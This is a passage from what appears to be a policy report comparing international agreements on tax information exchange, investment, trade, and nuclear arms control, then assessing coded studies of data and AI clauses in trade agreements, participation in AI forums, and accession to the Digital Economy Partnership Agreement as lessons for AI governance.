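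Several checks supported the 11 percent estimate. Deposits that banks place with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. Deposits also had not already been falling in the country pairs that later signed treaties. The evidence of shifting is somewhat weaker, because it disappeared when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for all factors specific to each home country and each haven in each year. They still concluded that a comprehensive multilateral agreement would work better, since it would leave evaders nowhere to move their money.

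Governments adopted something close to this within a few months of the study's publication. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks identify accounts held by residents of other countries and report them to their own tax authority, which sends the information to the owner's home country every year without waiting for a request. The OECD published the standard in July 2014. That October, 51 governments signed an agreement to apply it, and about fifty more joined later, according to Lukas Hakelberg's book *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*. By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data, and the exchanges in 2024 covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

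Hakelberg (2014), in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation*, argues that havens gave up a profitable business so quickly because of American pressure. A 2010 US law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), required foreign banks to report their American clients and put a 30 percent tax on US payments to banks that refused. This was the kind of outside penalty that Nordhaus recommends for climate clubs. The havens accepted bilateral agreements with Washington, and a most-favoured-nation clause in a 2011 EU directive then extended the concession within Europe. The clause required any member that gave a non-EU country closer tax cooperation to offer the same to its EU partners. Once Luxembourg and Austria had given in to the United States, they owed other EU members equivalent information.

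Outside the EU, where the clause did not apply, the American agreements weakened the havens' bargaining position. Hakelberg (2017) points out in *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* that a haven that had changed its secrecy laws for the United States could no longer cite those laws when other countries asked for information. The timing fits this account well. In April 2013, Luxembourg's prime minister cited the "radical position of the United States" when announcing that the country would join the automatic exchange. But he also cited the international trend, and five large EU states were pressing for the same result, so it's hard to say what American pressure would have achieved alone.

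In tax, the OECD adopted the central method of the American FATCA agreements, and governments then joined a common multilateral agreement. The multilateral agreement did not replace the older arrangements, since the FATCA agreements are still in force and 139 jurisdictions still exchanged information on request in 2024. The United States never joined the common standard that its bilateral agreements had made possible.

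Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, found that deposits in havens fell by 11.9 percent relative to other countries after the havens passed laws to implement the standard. Deposits in the United States then rose by 10.9 percent relative to other non-havens, so some of the money had probably moved there. Other estimates of the fall in haven deposits are larger. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) cite one of 22 percent, and Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Information*, put the average at 26 percent.

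Havens varied widely around that average. Alstadsæter and colleagues also examined bank transfers to Norway from 41 havens, looking for accounts whose registered owner was in a second haven, a common sign of a shell company. After the standard took effect, transfers from these accounts rose by up to 73 percent where the haven enforced the rules strictly and did not change where enforcement was weak. Havens that enforce the rules may differ in other ways too, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out the richest countries.

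A fall in deposits is an imperfect measure, because owners can start paying tax on money they leave abroad. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) used Danish tax records in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* and estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap. But Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, and Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, warns that other countries may not do as well. Parrinello also reports that the wealth that havens disclose is about 40 percent below independent estimates of what they hold. Some owners moved their money into property, which the standard did not cover. About 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate.

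Poorer countries complain instead that a government must be able to collect and send data before it can receive any, which shuts out some of the tax authorities that need the information most. The UN is now negotiating a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation, with a final text due in mid-2027, according to the Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026). The question of who should write the rules is therefore still open, even though the existing standard has more than a hundred participants.

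### Investment: thousands of treaties and no common one

In 1959, West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern bilateral investment treaty. In such a treaty, each government promises to protect the other country's investors, for example by compensating them if it seizes their property. Most later treaties also let an investor take the host government to international arbitration. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 385 bilateral investment treaties at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later. The 173 countries involved could have formed 14,878 pairs, so even then only about one pair in eight had a treaty.

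The bilateral treaties resemble one another closely, partly because governments modeled them on the same multilateral draft. The OECD completed this draft convention on the protection of foreign property in 1967, but its members never opened it for signature. Supporters of small AI agreements hope for influence in the opposite direction, from small agreements to multilateral ones.

OECD governments tried again in May 1995, when they began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. They planned to agree on high standards among the 29 members, most of them rich, and then let other states join. They missed their first deadline in 1997. Campaigners obtained a draft that year and published it online, and hundreds of organisations joined a campaign against it. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended in December.

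Campaigners and many journalists credited public opposition with defeating the agreement. Edward Graham, an economist who followed the negotiations, argued in *Fighting the Wrong Enemy* (2000) that the agreement was in serious trouble before the campaign took hold. Governments had asked for long lists of exceptions, France and Canada wanted to exclude culture, and Europeans objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. Business groups lost interest as the exceptions multiplied. The two explanations are compatible, since an agreement with few supporters is easier for campaigners to defeat.

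Developing countries had no vote in the OECD talks, but their incentives offer a deeper explanation. In *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued that these countries would do better by jointly refusing strong rights for investors, but that each one alone can attract investment away from its rivals by granting those rights. Guzman, Zachary Elkins and Beth Simmons later tested this idea on treaties from 1960 to 2000 and found that a country was more likely to sign once its competitors for investment had done so. The competition that spread bilateral treaties could therefore make a common one harder to reach. Rich countries could get strong terms from one partner at a time, while developing countries had more bargaining power when they negotiated together.

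The failure can be overstated. Stephan Schill argued in *The Multilateralization of International Investment Law* (2009) that the treaties together work much like a multilateral system. Their wording is similar, arbitrators cite one another's decisions, and most-favoured-nation clauses let an investor claim better treatment that the host country has promised to investors from another country. But arbitrators have disagreed about how far those clauses reach, and no common body can correct their decisions.

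In a rare case, regional law has also replaced bilateral investment treaties. In 2020, 23 EU members agreed to end more than a hundred such treaties with one another, leaving EU law to govern the subject. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that the arbitration clause in one of these treaties was incompatible with EU law. Few regions have a court with that authority, and no court has it worldwide.

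### Trade: critical mass and two opposed findings

At a WTO conference in Singapore in December 1996, the first 29 participants in the Information Technology Agreement agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related goods. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, they had to do the same for imports from every WTO member, including those that had made no cuts. In Gilligan's terms the benefit was not excludable, so the theory predicts free-riding.

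The participants dealt with this by setting a critical mass. The agreement would take effect only if states accounting for about 90 percent of world trade in the products had joined by April 1997. The first signatories accounted for roughly 83 percent. Suppose the states that have joined account for 88 percent of the trade, and a state with 4 percent is deciding whether to join. The agreement takes effect only if that state joins, so it cannot free-ride by staying out. For the larger traders, the threshold worked like a milder version of the unanimity condition in Gilligan's model.

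Enough states joined in time, and the agreement now has more than 80 participants, accounting for about 97 percent of the trade. Once the total had passed 90 percent, a small trader could safely stay out, and Brazil and South Africa did. Trade scholars usually explain the agreement's success by the dominance of a few economies, which gained enough from one another's tariff cuts to tolerate some free-riding. Their electronics companies also bought parts from many countries and wanted the tariffs gone. Some later members joined as part of a larger bargain. China, for instance, promised to take part when it entered the WTO in 2001.

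Countries that joined an agreement did not always accept more demanding terms later. When about 50 WTO members extended the Information Technology Agreement to 201 more products in 2015, India, which had joined the original agreement, stayed out. Its government blamed the original agreement for damaging the country's electronics industry.

The agreement is a single case, whereas economists have tested Bhagwati's question about regional trade deals on thousands of tariffs. Their answers conflict, as Bown and Tovar (2016) describe. Nuno Limão's *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006) examined the tariffs that the United States negotiated in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986–94. The United States cut its general tariff by less on products that it already imported on special terms from preferential partners than on similar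 products that it did not import on those terms, which suggests that the special deals had held back wider cuts. Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found a similar effect for several of the EU's trade agreements, though not when new members joined the EU itself.

The comparison would mislead if preferential partners happened to sell the goods that American industry most wanted to protect. Limão tried to correct for this statistically and also proposed a mechanism. Large economies often use trade preferences to obtain cooperation on other matters, such as labour standards or intellectual property. *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* shows that a general tariff cut makes those preferences less valuable, which weakens the threat of withdrawing them. This gives the large economy a reason to keep its general tariff high.

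Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* (2008). They followed tariffs industry by industry in ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001. When a country cut its tariff for a regional partner, it tended to cut its general tariff in the same industry afterwards. The effect was larger when the partner was an important supplier. It did not appear in customs unions, whose members share one external tariff and cannot lower it alone. A likely reason is that a regional deal can lead a country to buy from a costlier partner and lose tariff revenue, and a lower general tariff reduces that waste.

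Both findings may be right, because they concern different countries and different kinds of cut. Rich economies bargained over the American and European tariffs in world trade talks. The Latin American tariffs were those that governments actually charged, which often started high and which governments could lower on their own. Limão's mechanism seems more relevant to AI when a leading state offers chips or computing capacity in exchange for cooperation on security, because giving every state the same access would remove its leverage. States that only exchange test methods have no such leverage to lose, so there is less reason to expect their agreement to block a wider one.

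### Arms control: texts written by a few powers

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began talks on ending nuclear tests in Geneva in 1958. The talks stalled over how to check for underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July, the three governments left underground tests out of the proposed ban and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

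The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963 and opened it to all states three days later. More than 100 states had signed by the time it took effect in October. Most of them had no nuclear weapons to test, so they gave up very little by joining. France and China, which would have given up more, refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, while the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground into the early 1990s. A treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not.

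The Non-Proliferation Treaty involved more bargaining with states outside the founding group. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, at Ireland's suggestion. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Under the drafts, five states could keep nuclear weapons and all others would renounce them. States without the weapons demanded something in return, and the final text affirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

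A few great powers wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a wider body then changed the text. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it took effect in March 1970. France and China joined only in 1992. About 190 states have joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a form of collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two were rivals, but each lost influence when another country acquired nuclear weapons, so they cooperated to stop the spread, and each pressed its own allies to join. On this account, the treaty grew because its founders shared an interest in restraining others and had the means to do it. The treaty did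 much less to restrain the superpowers themselves, who left the size of their own arsenals to separate talks.

Those talks produced the bilateral START treaties, which reduced American and Russian strategic weapons and let each side inspect the other. No third country ever joined, and China declined an American invitation to arms talks in 2020. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. A bilateral agreement can thus have detailed rules and strong inspections without ever gaining more members.

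### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Four fields are too few to estimate a success rate. If tax, information technology and nuclear arms count as successes and investment as a failure, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent. That interval also assumes a random sample, but scholars mostly study agreements that became important, and bilateral initiatives that lapsed after a change of government leave little to study. Wasil and colleagues, for example, draw lessons for AI from five security arrangements that governments had succeeded in creating. They can compare how those arrangements work, but they can't tell how often attempts to create one fail.

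The successes also had powerful backers. The United States could close its financial market to foreign banks, a few large economies dominated trade in electronics, and the two superpowers could press their allies to give up nuclear weapons. It's therefore hard to know whether starting small helped or whether these states would have got what they wanted anyway. If success depends on powerful backers, the American position on AI at the UN looks like a serious obstacle. But the tax case is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, because the United States used bilateral pressure for its own purposes and other governments built a multilateral standard on the results without the United States.

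Relocation is probably the most useful parallel, although it would work differently for AI. An owner can move a bank deposit in a day, but a company needs years to build a large data centre in another country. Companies might therefore avoid rules on training more slowly than depositors avoided the bank treaties. They could avoid rules on releasing models much faster, because they can serve customers over the internet from a country that has no such rules.

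The biggest difference may be how easily governments can check that others are complying.

| Agreement | What a check must establish | Who can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Reporting Standard | Who owns a foreign account and how much is in it | Banks, then tax authorities | Shell companies; Denmark and Britain could match only 60 percent of passive ones to their owners |
| Investment treaties | Whether a government mistreated an investor | Arbitrators, if the investor brings a claim | No routine monitoring |
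| Information Technology Agreement | What tariff a country charges on a listed product | Any exporter | Disputes over whether the list covers a new product |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Whether a nuclear explosion took place in the air, in space or under water | Other states, with their own instruments | Underground tests remain legal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Whether nuclear material stays in civilian use | International inspectors | Undeclared sites, as in Iran before 2002 |
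| Possible limits on AI models | What a model can do, or how much computation its training used | Developers and AI safety institutes | Immature tests; more efficient training methods |

Dangerous abilities in an AI model are harder to observe than tariffs or atmospheric explosions, because a small change in the wording of a test can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A common text on AI testing could therefore have little effect, like the Common Reporting Standard in a tax haven with weak enforcement, where Alstadsæter and colleagues found no response.

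For this reason, most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate the amount of computation used in training. Computation is more like nuclear material than a model's abilities are, because it needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any threshold would soon go out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved each year, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in three years to cover equally capable models. The ban negotiated in 1963 still made sense decades later because atmospheric explosions did not become harder to detect.

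In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Inspections of frontier AI models could pose a similar risk, because inspectors who examine a model closely enough to assess it could learn how to build one.

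## What studies of treaty texts show

Researchers can compare the wording of AI agreements by coding them, which means reading each text with a fixed list of questions and recording the answers as numbers or categories. A coder might note whether an agreement covers data privacy, then whether its parties "shall" protect privacy or merely "recognise" its importance. Coding can expose copying between agreements that a reader of only one would miss. But the results depend on which questions the coders ask, and they do not show whether governments keep their promises.

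### Scoring sixteen trade agreements

Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, coded 16 trade agreements involving 50 countries. They drew the sample from DESTA, a database of trade agreements, and checked their coding against TAPED, a dataset on e-commerce and data clauses. They looked for rules in five domains:

- data privacy
- the flow of data across borders
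- public access to government data
- data sovereignty, mainly whether a government may make companies keep their computers on its territory
- domestic data infrastructure, such as digital identity systems

An agreement gets three scores from 1 to 5 for each domain it covers, and nothing for a domain it omits.

| Points | Structure | Location | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Footnote | Side agreement | Recognition |
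| 2 | General mention within an article | Annex | Encouragement |
| 3 | Sub-article | Interpretative note | Recommendation |
| 4 | Specific article | General mention in the main text | Strong commitment, such as "shall endeavour" |
| 5 | Specific chapter | Dedicated section in the main text | Enforceable obligation |

If an agreement mentions a domain several times, only the strongest mention counts. An agreement can score up to 15 points in each of the five domains, for a maximum of 75. The Agreement AI Index is the total divided by five, so it ranges from 0 to 15.

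The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific states signed in 2018, shows how the scoring works. Its privacy rule is in a sub-article (3 points) of the main text (4) and is an obligation (5), for a total of 12 points. The rules on data flows and on the location of computers each have their own article (4) and a dedicated section (5), and both are obligations (5), for 14 points each. The agreement scores zero in the other two domains. Its total is 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, and its index is 8.

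The same arithmetic gives these results for the whole sample:

| Agreement | Domains covered | Commitment points | Total out of 75 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–UK trade agreement | 3 | 15 | 41 | 8.2 |
| CPTPP and seven others | 3 | 15 | 40 | 8.0 |
| Australia–Singapore digital agreement | 3 | 10 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) | 3 | 7 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) | 2 | 10 | 18 | 3.6 |
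| Canada–EU trade agreement | 2 | 3 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Southeast Asian e-commerce agreement, China–Mauritius, Korea–Israel | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |

Khorana and Mahate conclude that the agreements are converging faster on which subjects they cover than on how binding their rules are. All 16 agreements cover data flows and 12 cover privacy, but only seven cover the location of computers, four government data and one domestic infrastructure. Nearly all place their rules on data flows and privacy in the main text, but the strength of those rules varies much more, from full obligations to promises of dialogue.

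The evidence for change over time is weaker. The median score of 40 is higher than the average of 30 because some low scores pull the average down. Khorana and Mahate treat this gap as a sign that newer agreements are stronger, but neither figure reflects when agreements were signed. The CPTPP scored 40 in 2018, and no later agreement in the sample scored more than 41. Three agreements from 2019 and 2021 scored 8.

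There is better evidence of copying. Besides the CPTPP, seven agreements score exactly 40: the United States–Mexico–Canada agreement and those between the United States and Japan, Japan and the UK, Australia and the UK, South Korea and Singapore, the UK and Singapore, and New Zealand and the UK. Most of them use almost the same words as the CPTPP to require that each party "shall allow" data to cross borders. All seven include at least one state that had signed the CPTPP, so those states seem to have spread the clause by reusing it with new partners.

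China also accepted a much weaker form of the clause in RCEP, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific states. RCEP forbids its parties to prevent business data from crossing borders, except where a restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy. However, a footnote lets the government imposing the restriction decide whether it is necessary. A state with different interests can therefore adopt the wording of a copied clause without taking on much of the obligation.

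Khorana and Mahate also divide countries into rule-makers, which produce templates, and rule-takers, which adopt them. They call a country a rule-maker if it is in the top quarter for both its total index score from 2016 to 2024 and how fast that score grew. Japan, Canada, the UK, New Zealand and Singapore rank highest. However, this measures how often a country signs strong agreements, not whether it wrote them. Mexico ranks above the United States, which did much to shape the CPTPP's digital rules before it left the predecessor agreement in 2017, but its score doesn't include them. It's plausible that a few states write the templates, but showing this would require comparing treaty drafts and the proposals countries made in negotiations.

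### How far the scores can be trusted

The scoring gives equal weight to a rule's legal force and its place in the text. A single vague mention of data flows in the Southeast Asian e-commerce agreement receives 8 of 15 points, 4 of them for being in the main text. The weights also affect the ranking, since DEPA leads RCEP 30 to 18 on the total score but trails it 7 to 10 on commitment alone. Even the commitment score can mislead, because RCEP receives full marks for obligations that its footnotes largely undo.

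The coding of DEPA also contains errors. Khorana and Mahate give the agreement 1 point for its commitment on privacy because the parties only "recognise" its importance. But the treaty text, *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry), requires each party to "adopt or maintain a legal framework" protecting personal information, the same duty that earned the CPTPP 5 points. Their quotation on data flows comes from a different article, and they record nothing on the location of computers, although DEPA has an article on it. They score the provision on government data as an obligation, worth 5 points, but its wording is only "shall endeavour", which is worth 4.

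Scoring those articles by the standard applied to the CPTPP raises DEPA from 30 points to 53, the highest total in the sample. The articles on data flows and the location of computers might each deserve 1 point for commitment instead of 5, because the 2020 text only "affirms" the parties' existing commitments and exempts both articles from dispute settlement. That would lower the total to 45, still the highest. A protocol in force since March 2024 has made key provisions easier to enforce, according to UNED, a Costa Rican public university.

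Researchers often have two people code the same texts separately to catch such errors, but Khorana and Mahate do not report doing so. Some of their percentages fit a sample of 17 agreements, not 16. The broad patterns, such as the spread of data-flow clauses, are more reliable than the position of any one agreement.

The larger problem is that AI governance is not one of the five domains the index counts as "AI-relevant". DEPA has a whole article on AI, but that article earns no points. According to Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, the first trade agreement to mention AI was the one between China and Mauritius in 2019, so the older CPTPP, US–Mexico–Canada and Canada–EU agreements do not mention it. Yet China–Mauritius has one of the lowest scores in the sample.

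There is a reasonable case for including data rules, because AI systems need large amounts of data and often run on computers in other countries. Brookings (2023) argued that trade agreements already improve access to AI through their rules on data flows, local storage and source code (the human-readable instructions of a program). But these rules mostly restrict what governments may demand of companies. An agreement could score 75 points without requiring anyone to test a model before release, so the index measures openness to digital trade better than it measures AI safety.

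The count is much smaller when it includes only agreements that name AI. About 2.5 percent of trade agreements worldwide do so, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Of the 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine have provisions specifically on AI, and five mention it as part of broader cooperation. Khorana and Mahate's sample stops in 2024, so it leaves out newer texts such as the Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

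### Shared topics in 327 policy documents

Trade agreements are only a small part of what governments write about AI. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, examined 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to help sort passages by theme, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the final themes themselves and mapped the connections between them.

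One study of AI documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 found that all four forums share ten priorities, including digital transformation, education, gender equality and climate policy. It also argues that different rules can be "functionally equivalent", meaning that they achieve similar results by different means. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC documents favour trials under a regulator's supervision, while ASEAN's guidance recommends safeguards when a system goes into use. The African Union aims to reduce the underlying social inequalities, and the G20 calls for training data from many languages and cultures. On this view, governments could make their regulatory systems work together without first agreeing on one set of rules.

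The forums agree on topics, but somewhat less than the summary suggests. By the study's counts, only eight of the ten shared priorities are among the 15 most frequent themes in every forum. Of the other two, AI's effect on work is in the top 15 only for APEC and the African Union, and risks from AI, the theme closest to safety, only for the African Union and the G20. The forums also overlap in membership and draw on common sources, such as the OECD Principles, so their similar priorities are not four independent results.

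Functional equivalence is harder to establish. Turobov and colleagues compare the measures that the forums propose but do not test whether those measures reduce bias. A supervised trial and a more varied set of training data might have very different effects. Checking quotations by hand guards against fabricated quotations, but it would not reveal relevant passages the model missed.

The claim of equivalence is least convincing for data. APEC and the G20 promote moving data across borders, while the African Union's data framework defends a state's control over data produced in its territory. Turobov and colleagues concede that one policy framework could not combine these approaches, but call them equivalent because each suits its members' circumstances. That may explain why governments choose different rules, but it doesn't help a company when one agreement allows it to move data abroad and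 another country's law forbids it.

The project later grew to 1,041 documents, including texts from the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) again reported convergence where it had expected fragmentation. The larger collection covers the same four forums, so it extends the first study more than it tests its findings. The two sets of documents suggest that negotiators of a wider agreement would have no trouble setting an agenda, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would accept common obligations.

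### Which states take part

In a 2025 chapter, Natorski studied participation in AI forums rather than the wording of agreements. The chapter covers events up to mid-2025 and draws on public documents, attendance at UN meetings and at summits on military AI, and anonymous interviews with officials. It sorts forums by whether they are new or part of an older organisation, and by whether outsiders can join. For example, the OECD's Recommendation on AI is open to non-members, nine of which had adhered to it by 2024, while the African Union's AI strategy and ASEAN's guidelines are for those organisations' own members.

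New forums tend to start with a few like-minded states and add others later, much as supporters of small coalitions recommend. The number of states backing an American declaration on the military use of AI grew from 47 in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. But participation can shrink. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed at a meeting in Santiago in 2023 to work towards a regional AI council. Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean states attended the meeting but were not in the group of 17 that continued the work.

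States can also choose between rival groups, and these groups can be large even while states are divided over who should lead. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution from the United States and another from China. Each country then helped to lead a group of supporters at the UN, with about 70 and 80 participants respectively. The early sponsors of the American resolution were mostly richer countries, while those of the Chinese resolution were mostly developing countries.

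These figures record which states signed or endorsed an agreement or initiative, but not which ones send experts, propose text or change their laws. The full list of participants in China's Global AI Governance Initiative is also not public. The chapter's starting claim, that only a few states take part actively and continuously, is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Testing it would require attendance records and a count of each government's proposals across several forums.

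### Joining the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

DEPA allows a more direct test of accession because it has an article on AI, was designed to admit new members and has a published joining procedure. In the article, which is brief, the parties recognise the value of "internationally aligned" AI governance frameworks. They "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use, and to take account of recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. A government could meet these terms by publishing voluntary guidelines.

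Joining is much more demanding. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) Accession Process* sets out the steps:

1. The applicant notifies New Zealand, which shares the request with the other members.
2. A joint committee of all members decides by consensus whether to begin and sets up a working group.
3. The applicant shows the working group how it will comply with every existing provision and what laws it must change. It must also undertake joint projects with members.
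4. The working group recommends terms, again by consensus, and the joint committee must approve them by consensus.
5. The applicant normally has six months to accept formally. It becomes a member once 60 days have passed and every member has finished its own legal procedures.

A single member can therefore stop an application at several points, and each new member adds another potential veto.

South Korea joined the three founders in May 2024 and Costa Rica joined in September 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. By then, China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand had also applied. Eight applications to join a group of five fit Baldwin's domino theory.

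Costa Rica applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in December 2022 and waited until October 2023 for a working group (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group*, 2023). The members invited it to join in January 2025, and the whole process took about three years and nine months. Peru received its invitation in January 2026 but was still an applicant in September.

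China has waited longer. It applied in November 2021 and has had an accession working group, chaired by Chile, since August 2022, according to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group for China* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2022). Its membership would be the most informative for AI governance, because it is a leading AI developer and its approach to data differs from the founders'. China accepted RCEP's data-flow clause with an exception that it could interpret for itself, but DEPA's exception is narrower.

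But China's policies alone can't explain the delay. Canada also applied before Costa Rica, in May 2022, and was still waiting in September 2026. *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Work Group for Canada* (2022), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, dates Canada's working group to the same month as China's. Canada already accepts the CPTPP's stronger rules on data, so doubts about its ability to comply are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

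Accession to the CPTPP has also been slow. The UK became the first new member in December 2024. Costa Rica will be the second, probably in the second half of 2027, according to Scoop's *New Zealand Welcomes Costa Rica Joining CPTPP*. These records show that states will go through a long procedure to join a digital or trade agreement on its existing terms. They don't show that AI rules attract members, because DEPA also offers easier digital trade and its AI article requires almost nothing.

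### The data-flow clause at the WTO

The WTO would be the obvious place for small trade agreements to lead to a wider one. About 90 of its members negotiated an agreement on electronic commerce from 2019, and in July 2024 the governments leading the talks, Australia, Japan and Singapore, published a text. It covers subjects such as electronic signatures and consumer protection but has no general rule allowing data to cross borders, although all 16 agreements coded by Khorana and Mahate include such a clause in some form.

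One reason was that the United States, which had promoted the clause most strongly, changed its position. In October 2023, it withdrew its support for such rules at the WTO, giving the right to regulate priority over the free movement of data, according to the Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023). Although the clause had been widely copied, this had not committed even its main sponsor to supporting it in a larger forum. The withdrawal brought the United States closer to the EU, which treats privacy as a fundamental right and has its own data-protection rules on transfers abroad.

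Every WTO member must consent before a group of members can add an agreement to the organisation's rules, and India was among those that objected to the narrower text. Talks were still stalled in December 2025, according to *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025). The Information Technology Agreement did not face this problem because its participants could implement it by lowering their own tariffs. The e-commerce participants could apply their agreement among themselves outside the WTO, but it would then be another plurilateral agreement.

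### Trade agreements as carriers of AI rules

Kushe and Mugdha, two lawyers, conclude that states should govern AI through trade agreements for now. They consider a global AI treaty improbable because the United States, the EU and China regulate on such different principles. Governments already negotiate trade agreements, which can include joint committees and ways to settle disputes. Pairs of states could try out enforceable AI rules and later use the ones that work in a multilateral framework. Trade agreements also offer market access, which could give a reluctant state a reason to accept AI rules it would otherwise refuse.

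The existing AI clauses in trade agreements are a weak start. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 agreements that deal with AI to some extent, mostly in aspirational language. They propose giving each "shall endeavour" clause a timetable for becoming binding, and having a standing committee update technical annexes and carry out joint audits where necessary. Governments would also warn one another of AI safety incidents and give notice before restricting chip exports. These proposals would bring trade agreements much closer to safety work, but they ask governments to bind themselves on the subjects where they have been least willing to do so, and a timetable doesn't remove that reluctance.

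Another objection is that governments usually keep drafts confidential during trade talks, so people who know how to test AI models may see a clause too late to correct it. Khorana and Mahate recommend closer coordination between trade negotiators and the officials who regulate AI, data protection and competition. Governments also draft memorandums of understanding in private, so secrecy is not a reason to prefer them over trade agreements.

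The most serious objection is that trade rules could limit later regulation. Many agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it. Kushe and Mugdha point out that these clauses do not mention safety documents or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A regulator that wanted to inspect a frontier model might therefore face a trade complaint from the developer's home country. Khorana and Mahate add that states that adopt another country's template may struggle to change their commitments as their own AI policies develop.

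Katherine Tai, then US trade representative, used a similar argument to defend the American reversal at the WTO. She first cited a general need for "policy space" and later cited AI specifically. *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, from the American think tank AEI, rejects that reasoning. Brookings notes that data and source-code clauses have exceptions for legitimate aims such as privacy and consumer protection.

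How much those exceptions allow depends on who interprets them. Suppose a government requires AI companies to store their safety records on its territory so that inspectors can reach them quickly. Under the wording shared by DEPA and the CPTPP, the requirement must not discriminate unjustifiably or restrict companies more than its purpose requires. Another government could argue that remote access to records stored abroad would work just as well, and a CPTPP panel could decide the question. Under RCEP, the government that imposed the requirement decides whether it is necessary. This arrangement protects that government's freedom to regulate AI but gives its partners little assurance that it will keep its data commitments.

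## Agreements between national AI safety institutes

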